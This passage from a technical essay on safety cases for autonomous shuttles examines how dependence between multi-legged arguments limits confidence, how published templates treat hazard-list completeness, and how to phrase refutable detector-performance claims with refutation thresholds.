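*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyses this problem for an idealised safety system supported by two arguments. In the first, testers ran the system, checked its outputs with an oracle (a means of deciding whether each output is correct), and found no failures. In the second, engineers verified that the system met its specification. If the specification is wrong, the verification shows only that the system meets a wrong specification, and the oracle is more likely to be wrong too. For the shuttles, the ODD is part of the specification and the labellers' instructions are part of the oracle.

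A second argument can still be worth having. In one of Littlewood and Wright's more plausible examples, it reduced the doubt left by the first argument to a third. But they warn against assuming that two arguments that each give 90% confidence give 99% together, because that would require the arguments to be independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the combined confidence depends on the arguments being independent. If one argument gives 95% confidence and another 90%, and they are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. If the second removes only concerns that the first has already removed, the remaining doubt is 5%. When they also allow for being only 90% sure that the two arguments are diverse and sufficient, overall confidence falls to just under 90%, lower than for the first argument alone. That figure is too pessimistic as a final estimate, since a reader could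 ignore the second argument, but it is a good reason not to claim 99.5%.

Littlewood and Wright also found that entirely favourable evidence from a second argument can sometimes reduce confidence. Two reviews of the shuttle catalogue could have this effect. Suppose the team starts with these probabilities:

- 60% that the catalogue is complete and the reviewers are independent
- 20% that it is incomplete and the reviewers are independent
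- 20% that it is incomplete and both reviewers learned the subject from it.

Independent reviewers often suggest an addition even when nothing important is missing. Suppose each independent reviewer has a 50% chance of suggesting nothing if the catalogue is complete and a 5% chance if it is incomplete, while reviewers who learned from the catalogue never suggest anything. After one review with no suggestions, the probability that the catalogue is complete is 0.30 / 0.51, or 59%. After two, it falls to 0.15 / 0.3505, or 43%, because it is now more likely that the reviewers suggested nothing because they share the catalogue's omissions.

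The team can remove some of the dependence fairly cheaply. It can hire labellers who have never read the ODD and ask them only whether a person is in the shuttle's path. It can recruit critics who have not seen the grid. Staff can also record every contact, complaint and ambulance call on the routes, regardless of what the sensors detected. Any of these measures could alert the team to the person lying in the road.

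### Where published safety arguments put the premise

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems that use machine learning. To show that a set of safety requirements is sufficient, developers argue that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. For the system's own hazards, "complete" means that the requirements adequately cover every identified hazardous situation. Developers can show this with a table that matches requirements to known hazards. The same approach applies to the learned component, where developers might use HAZOP to find all the ways it can contribute to a hazard.

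The requirements template assumes that the list of hazards is as complete as can be expected. A separate template for hazard analysis supports this premise with the argument that qualified people followed appropriate methods. The evidence includes minutes of review meetings, simulation results, incident reports and an analysis of the ODD. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to demonstrate, and they suggest addressing doubts about it by consulting a broader range of experts and running more simulations. Such evidence gives more support to the claim that the search was careful than to the claim that the list is complete.

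They also held two workshops to collect doubts about the templates. Every doubt about the requirements already had a place in the overall case, which they take as some assurance that its structure is sound. This saturation argument is better than most because the participants included outside experts from the United States and Germany, but a broad structure can have a place for a doubt without answering it.

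*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) finds that the 2021 templates are limited in how well they ensure completeness, and calls for a universal way to break down safety arguments. Such a breakdown would be another generative scheme. It could keep developers from forgetting a branch of the argument, but working through every branch would not by itself make the case complete.

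Safety arguments for perception in cars often combine measured failure rates with evidence that developers have dealt with known weaknesses of neural networks. This evidence rests on the assumption that the developers' list of weaknesses, usually drawn from published lists, is complete. A failure rate could provide independent support, but developers can rarely run enough representative tests to rely on it alone. If they use the list to justify extending their test results to untested conditions, the failure rate is no longer an independent check on the list.

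Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, review work on dividing the ODD into "micro-ODDs", small and very detailed pieces. Developers check that the training data represent each piece and that the detector performs well in it. Thomas and Conrad consider this an adequate way to show that tests cover the requirements. The method supports the claim that developers have tested every piece, but it assumes that the pieces cover the whole ODD and that the ODD leaves out nothing relevant.

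Testers of conventional software have a second check on the requirements. They look for code that no test has run, because it may reveal an unintended function or a missing requirement. Thomas and Conrad explain that this check fails for a neural network because one randomly chosen input can run most of the code. They propose handling the remaining doubts by estimating and managing the uncertainty in each argument. This makes the doubts visible but adds no separate support for completeness.

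The review also draws on the train study by Schnitzer and colleagues. In that study, the premise enters at the first step, when experts choose a list from the literature. To address poor design choices, they suggest a checkable requirement that a set number of independent experts approve the reasons for each design choice. They suggest no such requirement for the completeness of the list.

### Wording a claim that can fail

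The shuttle team could avoid the word "complete" and make two predictions. For shuttles with software version 4.2 on the two routes, in daylight and at up to 20 km/h, from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027:

1. Whenever the detector misses a person, the circumstances will match at least one hazard test in version 3 of the catalogue.
2. The detector will miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 people who come within 10 metres of the front of a shuttle, whatever the cause.

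"Person" means anybody, in any posture, on foot or using any vehicle or device. A miss means the detector does not report the person in time for the shuttle to stop.

The team gives the assessor a dated copy of the tests before the period begins. The assessor checks the results, has outsiders relabel a sample of the 30,000 trial encounters, and measures how many ordinary encounters match a hazard test. If 95% do, a miss from an unlisted cause would probably match one by chance, so the first prediction could hardly fail. If only 30% do, such a miss would usually match none, which would show that the catalogue is incomplete. The 504 tests of ordinary conditions do not count as hazard tests, because every encounter within the ODD matches one of them.

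A single miss that matches no hazard test refutes the first prediction. Two outside reviewers separately judge whether each miss matches a hazard test, and if they disagree, the team treats it as unmatched.

Refuting the second prediction takes more events. Each day, staff watch a random tenth of the shuttles' video without seeing the detector's output. If this sample contains 120 encounters a day, they will have reviewed 30,000 after 250 days. At exactly the permitted rate, they would expect to find three misses and have a 3.4% chance of finding seven or more, so the team counts seven misses as refuting the prediction. If the true rate were five times the limit, the seventh miss would come after about four months on average. That is too slow to be the only safeguard, so the operator also suspends the service after any contact with a person.

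The claim no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong, once the software or cameras change, the route is diverted, or a new type of road user accounts for more than 1 in 1,000 encounters in a month's video. After any of these changes, or after a refuted prediction, the team opens a defeater against the claim. The safety case is then unsupported until the team resolves the defeater, so the case should state in advance how the service will run in the meantime, for example at 10 km/h with an attendant who can brake.
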